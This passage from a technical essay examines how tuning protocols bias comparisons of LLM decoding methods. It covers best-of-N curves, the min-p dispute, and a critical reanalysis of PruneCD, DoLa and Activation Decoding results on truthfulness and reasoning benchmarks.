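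The experimenter should choose the research question first, then write down the rest of the design before running the test. This record should include each method's candidate configurations, the rule for picking one, and which benchmark questions are for choosing and which for scoring. It should also name the benchmark versions and metrics, the scale and weights for the average, and any categories. A rule for ties is also useful, because two neighbouring strengths will often score within a question or two of each other. The simplest rule is to take the one closer to greedy decoding, which for contrastive decoding means the smaller λ.

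## Which methods each protocol favours, and how to equalise tuning

Writing down the design stops an experimenter from switching to whichever protocol gives a favoured method the best results, but each protocol still suits some methods better than others.

| Protocol | Helps | Hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Per-task tuning | Methods with many settings, because each extra configuration can raise the best score on a benchmark and never lowers it | Greedy decoding and methods with few settings, because they have little or nothing to adapt |
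| Authors' defaults | New methods whose authors set the defaults after seeing the same benchmarks | Older methods, because their defaults may suit older models and other tasks |
| Source task | Methods whose best setting on the source task happens to suit the other benchmarks | Methods with a good compromise setting that isn't the best one on the source task |
| Best average in hindsight | Methods with large search grids, because one of many configurations is likely to suit this mix of benchmarks or to be lucky on it | Methods with small grids, and methods that need a different setting for each benchmark |
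| Leave one task out | Methods whose scores barely depend on the setting, because a poor choice costs them little | Methods that work well only in a narrow range, because the other tasks may point outside it |
| Equal number of tries | Methods with few settings, because a handful of tries covers most of their options | Methods with many settings, because the same number of tries covers a smaller share |

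Published defaults can reflect a lot of earlier tuning. For example, someone who runs DoLa "untuned" on TruthfulQA or GSM8K is using settings already fitted to those benchmarks, and following the advice on which layers to use for each benchmark is also per-task tuning.

Choosing the configuration with the best average in hindsight still favours methods with large grids, even though it allows each method only one configuration. Averaging over four equally large benchmarks only halves the random variation in scores. By the earlier calculation, the best of 16 equally good and independent configurations would beat greedy decoding by about 1.2 pp on average, while the best of two would beat it by about 0.4 pp.

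### Equal tuning budgets

A second remedy is to tune every method with the same budget, meaning the same number of configurations tried before reporting a score. If two methods get nine tries each and their scores are about equally noisy, picking the best result inflates both scores by about the same amount. Most of this selection optimism then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

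Equal tuning budgets don't cancel out adaptation gain. In the earlier example, giving methods A and B two tries each per task would still leave A ahead, although B is better for someone who has to keep one configuration. Equal budgets can therefore complement a fixed-configuration test but can't replace it.

An experimenter can show results for every tuning budget instead of picking one. A best-of-N curve plots the expected score after trying N configurations at random and keeping the best. It needs no extra runs once every configuration in the grid has a score.

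Suppose a method has five configurations, which score 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62. One random try gives 60 on average. Two tries can form ten different pairs. The better score is 62 in four of the pairs, 61 in three, 60 in two and 59 in one:

$$\frac{4\times 62 + 3\times 61 + 2\times 60 + 1\times 59}{10} = 61$$

Five tries cover the whole grid, so the best is always 62. In general, sort the $B$ scores from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(B)}$. The score $s_{(i)}$ is the best of $N$ when the draw includes it and the other $N-1$ come from the $i-1$ scores below it, which gives

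$$E[\text{best of } N] = \sum_{i=N}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{N-1}}{\binom{B}{N}}\, s_{(i)}$$

*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed reporting the expected best validation score as a function of the tuning budget. It compared trained models rather than decoding methods, and found that which model scored best could depend on the budget. A small model might look better after a few trials and a large one after many.

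Their formula allows the same configuration to come up more than once. If a share $F(v)$ of the configurations scores $v$ or less, the chance that all $N$ tries do so is $F(v)^N$. On the five scores this gives a slightly lower curve:

| Tries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tries different | 60 | 61 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 62 |
| Repeats allowed | 60 | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.4 | 61.6 |

The first version suits a small, complete grid, since nobody would knowingly test the same configuration twice. The choice is less obvious when the scores are a random sample from a much larger space of settings. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) criticised the 2019 formula as an estimator for that case. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) and found that the two biased ones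 led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. In either case, an experimenter should use the same version for every method.

A curve drawn from the test scores still contains selection optimism. To remove it, the experimenter can rank the configurations by their scores on one half of the questions and put their scores on the other half into the formula. Suppose the five configurations, in the same order, score 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 on the second half. With two tries, the configuration ranked higher on the first half scores 61 in four of the ten pairs and 60 in the other six. The curve therefore rises from 60 for one try to 60.4 for two and 61 for five, so tuning gains one point instead of two.

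The curve also helps when the baseline is greedy decoding, whose single score plots as a flat line. If greedy decoding scores 60.2 on the second half, the method is slightly behind after one random try and ahead after two. A reader who doesn't plan to tune can see that the method is, on average, no better than greedy decoding.

### The min-p dispute

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) uses best-of-N curves to re-examine the min-p sampling method. Its evidence covers creative writing and mathematical reasoning, not truthfulness, but the problem with the original comparison could arise with any decoding method.

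Min-p draws the next token at random from those with at least a fraction p of the top token's probability, the same rule as the threshold α in contrastive decoding. It was compared with top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens; top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p; and basic sampling, whose only setting is temperature. Min-p's developers had concluded that it performed better across benchmarks and temperatures.

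One of the original tests used a language model to judge creative writing. From data that the developers had posted, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. They also found two candidate scores for each method in one comparison. The reported figures were the higher one for min-p and the lower one for top-p:

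| Win rate against basic sampling at T = 1 | Min-p | Top-p | Min-p's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 52.01 | 50.07 | 1.94 |
| Higher score for both | 52.01 | 50.43 | 1.58 |
| Lower score for both | 50.14 | 50.07 | 0.07 |

The developers later changed top-p's figure to 50.43. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 3.7 points, so none of these leads means much.

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran their own search on GSM8K, one of the benchmarks in the original work:

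- **Models:** nine models from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.
- **Samplers:** basic, top-k, top-p and min-p.
- **Temperatures:** 31 values, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1.
- **Other settings:** six values each of k, top-p's p and min-p's p.
- **Random seeds:** three, with the scores averaged.

That makes 186 configurations for every sampler except basic, which has 31. To draw the curves, they picked N configurations of a sampler at random, for N from 1 to 100, and recorded the best score. They repeated this 150 times for each N and averaged the results.

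With equal budgets, min-p had no consistent advantage. In a blog post of the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was better for the other three.

Min-p's developers objected that the prompt format was meant only for Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had taken it from a command in the developers' own notebook. They reran the search with the standard format and got nearly the same results, except that min-p now scored higher for 2 of 12 models, both instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2. In the notes to their code, they mention a templating error that affected these same two models, so the exception may have nothing to do with min-p.

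The developers also responded with a new human evaluation, a revised paper and a public comment listing some of the changes. Schaeffer considers the comment misleading and incomplete. The developers still hold that min-p is better, especially at high temperatures, where other samplers produce incoherent text. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may sometimes help there, but point out that every sampler does worse at high temperatures than at ordinary ones.

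Much of this disagreement is about protocol. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the developers measured 67% for min-p, 48% for top-p and 10% for basic sampling at a temperature of 1.5. At 0.3, all three scored about 85%. Someone who needs a high temperature, perhaps for varied stories, should compare samplers at that temperature, where min-p scores highest. The choice of sampler hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers and can lower the temperature. A best-of-N curve is suited to this second case, because it lets every sampler avoid the temperatures at which it performs badly.

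The near-tie at large budgets is also partly due to the search grids, which all include a temperature of 0, where all four samplers become greedy decoding. If greedy decoding is close to the best that a model can do on GSM8K, every sampler will reach about the same score. The result is good evidence against a consistent advantage for min-p on this benchmark, but weak evidence that samplers are equivalent in general. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the broader conclusion needs more research.

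### What equal counts leave unequal

Nine tries for each method sounds fair, but someone still has to decide which nine. Take the method with scores from 58 to 62 and widen its grid with five poor configurations that all score 40:

| Tries | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grid | 60 | 61 | 62 | – |
| Widened grid | 50 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 62 |

The method hasn't changed, but it now looks far worse on a small budget. An experimenter could make a rival method look bad this way without changing its best configuration. In the min-p study, 20 of the 31 temperatures were above 1, where basic sampling deteriorates fastest, so the small-budget end of its curve partly reflects how far the temperature range extended.

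Too narrow a range causes the opposite problem, because the best setting may lie outside it. Closely spaced settings also add little to the search. Ten contrast strengths between 0.50 and 0.59 count as ten tries but will produce almost the same answers.

Testing each method at the same number of settings can still mislead, as it did in min-p's original human evaluation. Min-p and top-p were each tested at two values of p, one for low diversity and one for high. But top-p's low-diversity value was 0.1, which usually leaves only the most probable token and makes the sampler nearly greedy, so top-p did badly when people rated how varied the stories were. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, this value dragged down top-p's results when min-p's developers pooled all the settings. The developers replaced it with 0.9 in a new evaluation.

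Methods with different numbers of settings are harder to compare fairly. In the min-p study, 31 different tries cover all of basic sampling's grid but only a sixth of top-p's. Giving both methods the same number of tries therefore favours the simpler one, at least until the budget is large enough to cover both grids. This seems a reasonable penalty if users must also spend money or compute on each try, but the result is weak evidence of how good the more complex method could be.

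The count also leaves out exploratory runs made before the reported search. If researchers make fifty such runs, find that λ = 0.5 works well, and then search five values around it, they have tried 55 configurations but will probably report five. Competing methods rarely get that preparation. The best remedy is to test on benchmarks and models that weren't used to develop any of the methods. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can take each method's search range from its original paper, include its default, and report how many exploratory runs the new method had.

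Greedy decoding can't use a larger tuning budget. One option is to replace it with temperature sampling, which includes greedy decoding at T = 0 and can be tuned over as many settings as the other methods. This makes the baseline stronger if some temperature helps, and otherwise still gives it the same chance of a lucky high score. Another option is to tune something every method shares, such as the prompt wording, using the same candidates for all. If the final scores come from held-out questions, greedy decoding needs no compensation for the other methods' luck in tuning, and a single run is enough.

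### Reporting gain against budget

In *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report how much their method, Mixture of Inputs (MoI), gains as the budget grows, and also test it with a frozen configuration. After producing each token, a model ordinarily receives only that token as input. MoI instead gives it a blend of the chosen token and the alternatives, and a setting called β controls how much weight the chosen token gets.

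Zhuang and colleagues compared MoI with ordinary sampling on AIME, a competition mathematics benchmark, and Count Down 4, a set of arithmetic puzzles. They searched three temperatures and four values of top-p for both methods, plus six values of β for MoI, so they tried 72 configurations of MoI and 12 of ordinary sampling. They reported each method's best configuration on each benchmark, which is per-task tuning with more configurations for MoI. The best β depended on the task, with values up to 1 suiting AIME and higher values suiting Count Down 4.

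Zhuang and colleagues' budget curves show the expected gain from tuning one setting while the other two stay at their defaults. With 15 tries, tuning β adds nearly 7.5%, compared with 6.0–6.5% for temperature or top-p. The curves show which setting is most worth tuning, but not whether MoI beats ordinary sampling on an equal budget, because they measure improvement over the first random draw. A setting with some terrible values would therefore also have a steep curve. It's also unclear what the β curve means beyond six tries, because they describe drawing distinct values and β has only six.

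Plotting each method's expected best score against the number of random configurations tried, then comparing the curves at 12 tries, would have equalised tuning. Zhuang and colleagues do report the equivalent for one try, since a method's average over all configurations is its expected score for a single random try. MoI's average is higher in almost every comparison.

For the frozen test, they chose one configuration per method and model by its average on AIME and Count Down 4, then used it on two other benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming tasks. Averaged over four models, MoI's leads over ordinary sampling in percentage points were:

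| | AIME and Count Down 4 | GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Separate configuration for each benchmark | +2.3 | – |
| One configuration, chosen on AIME and Count Down 4 | +1.7 | +1.2 |
| Standard settings (β = 1, T = 0.6, top-p = 0.95) | – | +1.3 |

Using the same configuration for the first two benchmarks reduced MoI's lead by about a quarter. For DAPO-Qwen-32B, a near-tie on AIME became a loss of 3.1 pp. On the two benchmarks not used to choose the configuration, MoI led for all four models, by 0.6 to 3.3 pp. MoI's larger grid can't explain those results, since they weren't picked from a search.

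## One comparison run both ways: PruneCD, DoLa and Activation Decoding

Zhuang and colleagues' frozen test covered science and programming rather than truthfulness. Yu and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for truthfulness methods. They tuned PruneCD, DoLa, Activation Decoding and END separately for each benchmark, then repeated part of the comparison with mostly fixed settings on the same three Llama models. They posted the results in September 2025 and published the same figures that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

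PruneCD still leads on average with fixed settings, and its gain over greedy decoding is about three-quarters of what it was with tuning. But the fixed test applies stricter rules to some methods than to others, and it omits TruthfulQA, where PruneCD's tuned gain was by far the largest.

### How the methods work

PruneCD is contrastive decoding in which the weaker predictor is the same model with k layers removed. To choose which layers to remove, Yu and colleagues first rule out the half that the model needs most for fluent text. They then remove each remaining layer on its own, measure how far the model's MC1 score on TruthfulQA falls, and prune the k layers that cause the largest drops. In one example with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are layers 6, 7, 9 and 12. A model without them should still write fluently but get more facts wrong.

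Yu and colleagues argue that DoLa's early layers are too uninformative to serve as the contrast. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, the average entropy was 1.37 for the 8B model's own predictions, 2.27 for the pruned model's and 11.75 for the early layers'. The highest possible entropy with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens is 11.76, so the early-layer predictions were almost uniform. Subtracting them lowers every token's score by nearly the same amount and should rarely change which token ranks first. If DoLa's results on this model differ a lot from greedy decoding's, the cause is probably something else, such as the repetition penalty.

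Activation Decoding comes from Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts*. For each candidate token, it looks at one layer's output at every position in the prompt and computes how probable the candidate would be there. Chen and colleagues found that correct answers tend to stand out at a few positions, while wrong ones are spread more evenly. They measure this spread as an entropy, E, and lower the probability of candidates with a high one:

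$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda E(x)}$$

Suppose Seattle has a probability of 0.42 and Olympia 0.40, and Seattle's entropy is higher by 0.1. Olympia then overtakes Seattle if λ exceeds 0.49. Here λ multiplies an entropy, so its values aren't comparable with PruneCD's contrast strength.

END uses the same formula with a different entropy. In *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) track each candidate token's probability across a range of middle and late layers, divide the values by their sum, and take the entropy of the result. A token that stays at 0.1 in four layers has an entropy of 1.39. A token with probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.36 has an entropy of 0.43, so at λ = 1 END raises its probability by a factor of 2.6 relative to the steady token. Wu and colleagues take a sudden late rise as a sign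 that the token carries factual knowledge.

### The search behind the tuned scores

For the 8B model, Yu and colleagues describe these searches:

| | Settings searched | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| DoLa | Lower or upper half of the layers | 2 |
| Activation Decoding | Layer 26, 28, 30 or 32; λ of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 | 16 |
| END | α of 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001; λ of 1, 2 or 3 for TruthfulQA's open-ended form and StrategyQA, and 0.25, 0.375 or 0.5 for the rest | 9 for each type of task |
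| PruneCD | 3 to 8 removed layers; λ from 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA and from 0.1 to 0.3 elsewhere | 6 times the number of λ values |

They don't give the spacing of PruneCD's λ values. Steps of 0.1 would mean 36 configurations on TruthfulQA and 18 on each of the other benchmarks, and finer steps would mean more. So PruneCD probably had the largest search, and DoLa certainly had the smallest.

END's scores should be read with extra caution. Wu and colleagues also chose a layer bucket for each benchmark, but Yu and colleagues don't mention doing so when they describe their search. Wu and colleagues' paper gives an address for the code, but Yu and colleagues report that no code was publicly available and wrote their own version. The formula in Wu and colleagues' paper also lacks the minus sign that entropy needs, so someone who followed it literally would favour steady tokens over rising ones,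 which is the opposite of what the method intends.

The two groups' results for END differ widely. Wu and colleagues report that it raised Llama-2-7B-chat's combined score on open-ended TruthfulQA from 39.4 to 61.2. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised the 8B model's score from 37.3 to 41.4 and lowered the 3B model's. The models and judges also differ, so the gap isn't necessarily due to the new code.

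### Gains under both protocols

For the fixed test, Yu and colleagues chose the number of layers PruneCD removes by MC1 score on TruthfulQA and set its λ to 0.2 on every benchmark. For DoLa, they used the layer bucket with the best MC1 score throughout. They also chose Activation Decoding's layer on TruthfulQA, but still tuned its λ for each benchmark.

This table gives differences from greedy decoding in percentage points, with the tuned result before the arrow and the fixed one after it. TriviaQA and Natural Questions use exact match. Yu and colleagues rounded most of the fixed scores to one decimal place.

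| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, DoLa | +0.29 → +0.3 | +0.36 → +0.3 | −2.00 → −2.0 | +0.99 → +0.99 |
| 8B, Activation Decoding | +0.44 → +0.3 | +0.39 → +0.1 | +0.27 → −0.7 | +1.29 → +1.29 |
| 8B, PruneCD | +0.49 → +0.5 | +0.64 → +0.3 | +1.14 → +0.2 | +4.25 → +4.25 |
| 3B, DoLa | −0.02 → 0.0 | +0.19 → +0.1 | +1.48 → +1.5 | +0.38 → −1.36 |
| 3B, Activation Decoding | +1.07 → +0.1 | +0.39 → 0.0 | +1.70 → +1.7 | +2.81 → −0.15 |
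| 3B, PruneCD | +1.09 → +0.8 | +0.72 → +0.7 | +2.88 → +2.3 | +4.55 → +3.49 |
| 1B, DoLa | +0.03 → 0.0 | −0.06 → −0.5 | +1.18 → +1.2 | +0.53 → −0.15 |
| 1B, Activation Decoding | +0.12 → +0.1 | +0.19 → +0.2 | +2.27 → +2.3 | +1.74 → +1.74 |
| 1B, PruneCD | +0.84 → +0.5 | +0.55 → +0.2 | +2.49 → +2.3 | +3.18 → +2.05 |

Averaged over the three models and four benchmarks, PruneCD's gain falls from 1.9 to 1.5 percentage points, Activation Decoding's from 1.1 to 0.6, and DoLa's from 0.3 to almost nothing, but their ranking stays the same.

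Some individual scores change much more than the averages. On GSM8K with the 3B model, DoLa and Activation Decoding both go from scoring above greedy decoding to scoring below it. Activation Decoding's λ was still tuned, so its whole drop of nearly 3 points comes from the choice of layer. Chen and colleagues had found in early experiments on another dataset that it made little difference which layer they chose within a range of deep layers, but that evidently doesn't hold for every model and task.

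On the 8B model, DoLa's scores are the same under both protocols apart from rounding, presumably because tuning picked the same bucket for the other benchmarks as for TruthfulQA. All three methods have identical GSM8K scores under both protocols on this model, which suggests that tuning also chose λ = 0.2 for PruneCD on GSM8K.

PruneCD's lead over Activation Decoding changes in both directions:

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
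|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.05 → 0.2 | 0.25 → 0.2 | 0.87 → 0.9 | 2.96 → 2.96 |
| 3B | 0.02 → 0.7 | 0.33 → 0.7 | 1.18 → 0.6 | 1.74 → 3.64 |
| 1B | 0.72 → 0.4 | 0.36 → 0.0 | 0.22 → 0.0 | 1.44 → 0.31 |

In the fixed results, PruneCD's GSM8K lead with the 1B model shrinks to 0.31 pp, or 4 of the 1,319 questions, and the methods tie on two other benchmarks to the precision reported. With the 3B model, its TriviaQA lead grows from almost nothing to about 0.7 pp. The case for choosing PruneCD is therefore much weaker for the 1B model and stronger for the 3B model.

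The scores also suggest that Yu and colleagues tuned on the questions they scored. They write that they searched for settings through "a validation run on the respective benchmark", without identifying the questions. Of the 36 tuned scores behind the gains above, 19 are higher than the corresponding fixed score by more than rounding can explain, and none is lower. If they had chosen settings on separate questions, the tuned configuration should sometimes have scored slightly lower than the fixed one, especially where the two are nearly equal. The pattern could also arise if the tuned settings really were better each time. On F1, which they may not have used for tuning, the fixed score is higher in two cases.

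### An earlier test by Activation Decoding's authors

Chen and colleagues had already run Activation Decoding both ways in 2024, with a more even-handed protocol. They first chose settings by two-fold validation on each benchmark. Then they chose the settings of every method on TruthfulQA and applied them to three other benchmarks, one of which, HotpotQA, asks questions that require combining several facts. The differences from greedy decoding in exact match were:

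| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, DoLa | +0.8 → +0.8 | +0.8 → +0.8 | +0.9 → +1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Activation Decoding | +2.0 → +0.6 | +1.4 → +0.6 | +1.2 → +0.3 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, DoLa | +0.2 → +0.2 | +0.7 → +0.7 | +1.5 → +1.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, Activation Decoding | +1.5 → +1.4 | +1.8 → +1.1 | +2.8 → +2.7 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, DoLa | +0.8 → +0.8 | +1.0 → +1.0 | +1.2 → +1.2 |
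| Llama-2-70B-chat, Activation Decoding | +0.9 → +1.1 | +1.4 → +0.5 | +1.7 → +1.6 |

(These come from subtracting the scores, because several of the gains printed beside them are wrong.)

On the 7B model, Activation Decoding beats DoLa on all three benchmarks with per-task tuning but loses on all three with settings from TruthfulQA. Its average gain falls from 1.5 to 0.5 pp. On the 13B model, it keeps most of its gain and its lead. Chen and colleagues conclude that both ways of choosing settings work, which is true in that Activation Decoding still beats greedy decoding everywhere. But for the smallest model, their claim that it "consistently outperforms" other methods depends on the protocol.

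On TriviaQA with the 70B model, the settings from TruthfulQA scored slightly higher than those tuned for TriviaQA. Such reversals are normal with two-fold validation. Yu and colleagues' exact-match and accuracy scores show none, which makes it look as if the settings behind those scores were tuned on the test data.

In the main text, Chen and colleagues say they chose the settings by the combined score on the source task, open-ended TruthfulQA. In the appendix, they say the source task was TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, which gave layer 26 and λ = 0.5 for the 7B model. Anyone who repeats the test would have to try both tasks.

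### Which methods the fixed test favours

Yu and colleagues point out that Activation Decoding had an advantage in their fixed test because it could still adapt its λ to each benchmark. This gave it four tries, while DoLa and PruneCD had one each. Its losses would probably have been larger under the same rule as DoLa and PruneCD.

DoLa had a disadvantage on reasoning tasks because it used the bucket selected on TruthfulQA, whereas Chuang and colleagues had chosen a different one for StrategyQA and GSM8K. If the bucket had been selected on GSM8K instead, DoLa would have kept its 0.38 pp gain on that task with the 3B model, but it might have done worse on others.

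PruneCD had the most valuable advantage, because only its number of removed layers was chosen on TruthfulQA. Its λ of 0.2 is in the middle of the range that Yu and colleagues had searched for the benchmarks in the fixed test, 0.1 to 0.3. Their range for TruthfulQA was 1.0 to 1.5, so a user who tuned both settings on TruthfulQA would have arrived at a λ at least five times as large. In the invented Washington example, that change in λ determines whether greedy decoding's answer is kept or replaced.

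Nobody has reported how PruneCD performs on GSM8K with λ at 1 or more. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, ordinary contrastive decoding at λ = 1 lowered LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score from 51.2 to 44.0. They used a separate 7B model as the weaker predictor, so PruneCD might lower the score less, but Yu and colleagues presumably had a reason to search such different ranges.

Even so, the fixed results contain a stronger test of PruneCD than the one Yu and colleagues emphasise. A reader can compare its fixed scores with its rivals' tuned scores, which gives the rivals both their adaptation gain and any lucky results:

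- **END:** PruneCD's fixed score is higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding END to the fixed test couldn't have changed first place unless its missing bucket search or new code had cost it a lot.
- **DoLa:** PruneCD is higher in 11 and level in one, so DoLa's unsuitable bucket doesn't explain PruneCD's lead.
- **Activation Decoding:** PruneCD is clearly higher in six and level to within 0.1 pp in five. It is lower on TriviaQA with the 3B model, by about 0.3 pp.

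These comparisons leave PruneCD's convenient λ as the main reason for doubt about its ranking.

The tuned and fixed results can't establish PruneCD's advantage over greedy decoding, because a repetition penalty may have made greedy decoding perform worse. Yu and colleagues write that they applied a penalty of 1.2, but don't make clear whether they also applied it to greedy decoding. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, such a penalty hurt ordinary decoding but slightly helped contrastive decoding. If the greedy runs included it, some of PruneCD's gain on GSM8K could come from the penalty hurting greedy decoding. This would affect the tuned and fixed results equally.

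### The missing TruthfulQA results

The fixed test covers neither form of TruthfulQA. These are the tuned results, including those for a Mistral model that Yu and colleagues tested only with tuning:

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open-ended, combined score** | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 37.34 | 37.90 | 37.64 | 59.81 |
| DoLa | 52.58 | 53.43 | 51.17 | 71.18 |
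| Activation Decoding | 45.44 | 54.93 | 45.38 | 68.01 |
| END | 41.38 | 35.05 | 44.10 | 70.67 |
| PruneCD | **79.04** | **60.04** | **58.13** | **77.31** |
| **Multiple choice, MC1** | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 38.61 | 31.01 | 26.84 | 47.09 |
| DoLa | 38.73 | 33.16 | 27.34 | 44.30 |
| Activation Decoding | 36.33 | 33.54 | 26.96 | 43.54 |
| END | 40.00 | 32.15 | 26.84 | 46.46 |
| PruneCD | **42.78** | **36.08** | **27.59** | **48.10** |

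PruneCD more than doubled the 8B model's combined score, from 37.34 to 79.04, by far the largest gain in the study. The score is the product of the percentages of truthful and informative answers, but the share of answers that were both also rose by at least 36 points. With PruneCD, 92.78% of answers were truthful and 85.19% were informative, so at least 78.0% must have been both. With greedy decoding, at most 42.0% could have been both.

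Most of the gain comes from informativeness, which rose from 42.03% to 85.19%, partly because PruneCD often adds a reason after "I have no comment". On the 1B model, PruneCD lowered truthfulness from 73.42% to 66.46% and raised informativeness from 51.27% to 87.47%. A reader who mainly wants to avoid false statements would prefer greedy decoding for that model, even though greedy decoding has the lower combined score.

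The repetition penalty could also contribute here. The TruthfulQA prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so a penalty that covers the prompt discourages the model from repeating it. If only the new methods had the penalty, they would refuse less often than greedy decoding even without their contrasts or entropies. This might explain why DoLa raised the 8B model's informativeness from 42% to 66% even though the prediction it subtracted was almost uniform.

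All of these scores come from a λ between 1.0 and 1.5. The contrast is much weaker at λ = 0.2, and PruneCD's other results don't show whether it would keep most of the gain or almost none of it.

The tuning and test questions for the multiple-choice scores may also overlap. On the 8B model, PruneCD answered 338 of the 790 questions correctly by MC1, 33 more than greedy decoding, but λ and the choice and number of layers to remove may have been tuned on the same questions. The fixed test avoids this problem because it uses only other benchmarks.

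PruneCD also doesn't lead on every multiple-choice metric. On Mistral it lowered MC2 from 65.13 to 60.38. END had the best MC3 on the 8B model, and Activation Decoding had the best MC2 on the 1B model.

### Does PruneCD beat greedy decoding on every task?

Yu and colleagues conclude from the fixed test that PruneCD "consistently outperformed greedy decoding across all tasks". All 18 of its fixed scores, counting exact match and F1 separately, are above greedy decoding's. Converting the margins to numbers of questions shows how strongly each one supports that conclusion. The ranges allow for rounding.

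| Extra correct answers with PruneCD | TriviaQA (11,313 questions) | Natural Questions (3,610) | StrategyQA (2,290) | GSM8K (1,319) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 51–61 | 10–13 | **4–5** | 56 |
| 3B | 85–95 | 23–25 | 52–54 | 46 |
| 1B | 55–65 | **6–8** | 52–53 | 27 |

(Yu and colleagues don't give StrategyQA's size, but all of their two-decimal scores on it match whole numbers of correct answers out of 2,290.)

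On StrategyQA with the 8B model, the claim depends on a margin of four or five questions. Even if PruneCD and greedy decoding disagreed on only 1% of the 2,290 questions, the standard deviation of the difference would be about five questions by the earlier formula. The margin on Natural Questions with the 1B model is nearly as small.

Yu and colleagues' own appendix contains a second fixed run that breaks the pattern. They compared PruneCD with Multilingual Contrastive Decoding, a method for non-English reasoning that also skips layers. For this run they again kept λ the same across tasks, but matched the number of removed layers to the other method's. They don't report either value. On the 8B model the results were:

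| | Greedy decoding | PruneCD, first fixed run | PruneCD, second fixed run | PruneCD, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 66.3 | 66.4 | **66.2** | 66.5 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 37.0 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.6 |
| Natural Questions, F1 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| StrategyQA | 75.4 | 75.6 | **75.0** | 76.6 |

PruneCD now falls below greedy decoding on StrategyQA, by 9 or 10 questions, and on TriviaQA's F1. With the 3B model, the second run scored higher than the first on both StrategyQA (69.9 against 69.3) and TriviaQA (53.3 against 53.1), so the configuration chosen on TruthfulQA was not the best shared one for that model. For the 8B model, a different reasonable choice of configuration is enough to overturn the claim of "across all tasks".

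### What survives, and how to rerun the test

With fixed settings, PruneCD still beats greedy decoding on GSM8K for all three models, by 27 to 56 correct answers, provided the greedy runs didn't have a harmful repetition penalty. Its gains on TriviaQA are small in percentage points but consistent, as are its gains on StrategyQA for the two smaller models. It also keeps its lead over DoLa. On GSM8K, it still clearly leads Activation Decoding for the 8B and 3B models, but its lead almost disappears for the 1B model.

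The claim that PruneCD works on every task with a single configuration doesn't hold, because its 8B result on StrategyQA changes sign between two fixed-configuration runs. The large gain on open-ended TruthfulQA is still only a tuned result. Yu and colleagues also report only a tuned result on Vicuna QA, where GPT-4o preferred PruneCD's answers in 111 of 160 judgments and greedy decoding's in 28.

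A symmetric rerun would use one rule for choosing every setting of every method. It would need the following:

1. **One grid for all benchmarks.** PruneCD's λ values should cover both of its old ranges, for example 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5. END needs all six of its λ values and its layer bucket, preferably in Wu and colleagues' own code.
2. **Two versions of greedy decoding,** with and without the repetition penalty.
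3. **Both forms of TruthfulQA,** with separate questions for choosing settings and for scoring. The questions used to rank PruneCD's layers belong with the first group.
4. **The same freedom for every method.** If Activation Decoding may adapt its λ to each benchmark, PruneCD should be able to as well.
5. **A published answer for every question,** so that others can count the disagreements between methods.

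On the 8B model, this makes 2 configurations of greedy decoding, 2 of DoLa, 16 of Activation Decoding, 36 of END (two buckets, three thresholds and six λ values) and 36 of PruneCD, or 92 in all. Running each on all 19,322 questions from TruthfulQA's open-ended form and the four benchmarks in the fixed test would require generating about 1.8 million answers. An experimenter could instead choose settings on half of TruthfulQA and 500 questions from each of the other four benchmarks, then run one configuration per method on the remaining questions, which would require about 300,000 answers.

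## Testing whether the remaining differences are real

A rerun with one configuration per method could still mislead if it used too few questions, a weak baseline or an unreliable judge. Sun's study, posted in June 2026 and extended later in the year, shows how much each of these problems can affect results for an instruction-tuned model. Unless noted otherwise, Sun's results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on open-ended TruthfulQA, with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. Each score is the share of answers that the judge marked both truthful and informative.

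### Seven DoLa configurations, all below greedy decoding

Sun ran seven versions of DoLa on 200 questions, on which greedy decoding scored 61.0%:

| Layers DoLa could subtract | Score | Difference from greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 58.0 | −3.0 |
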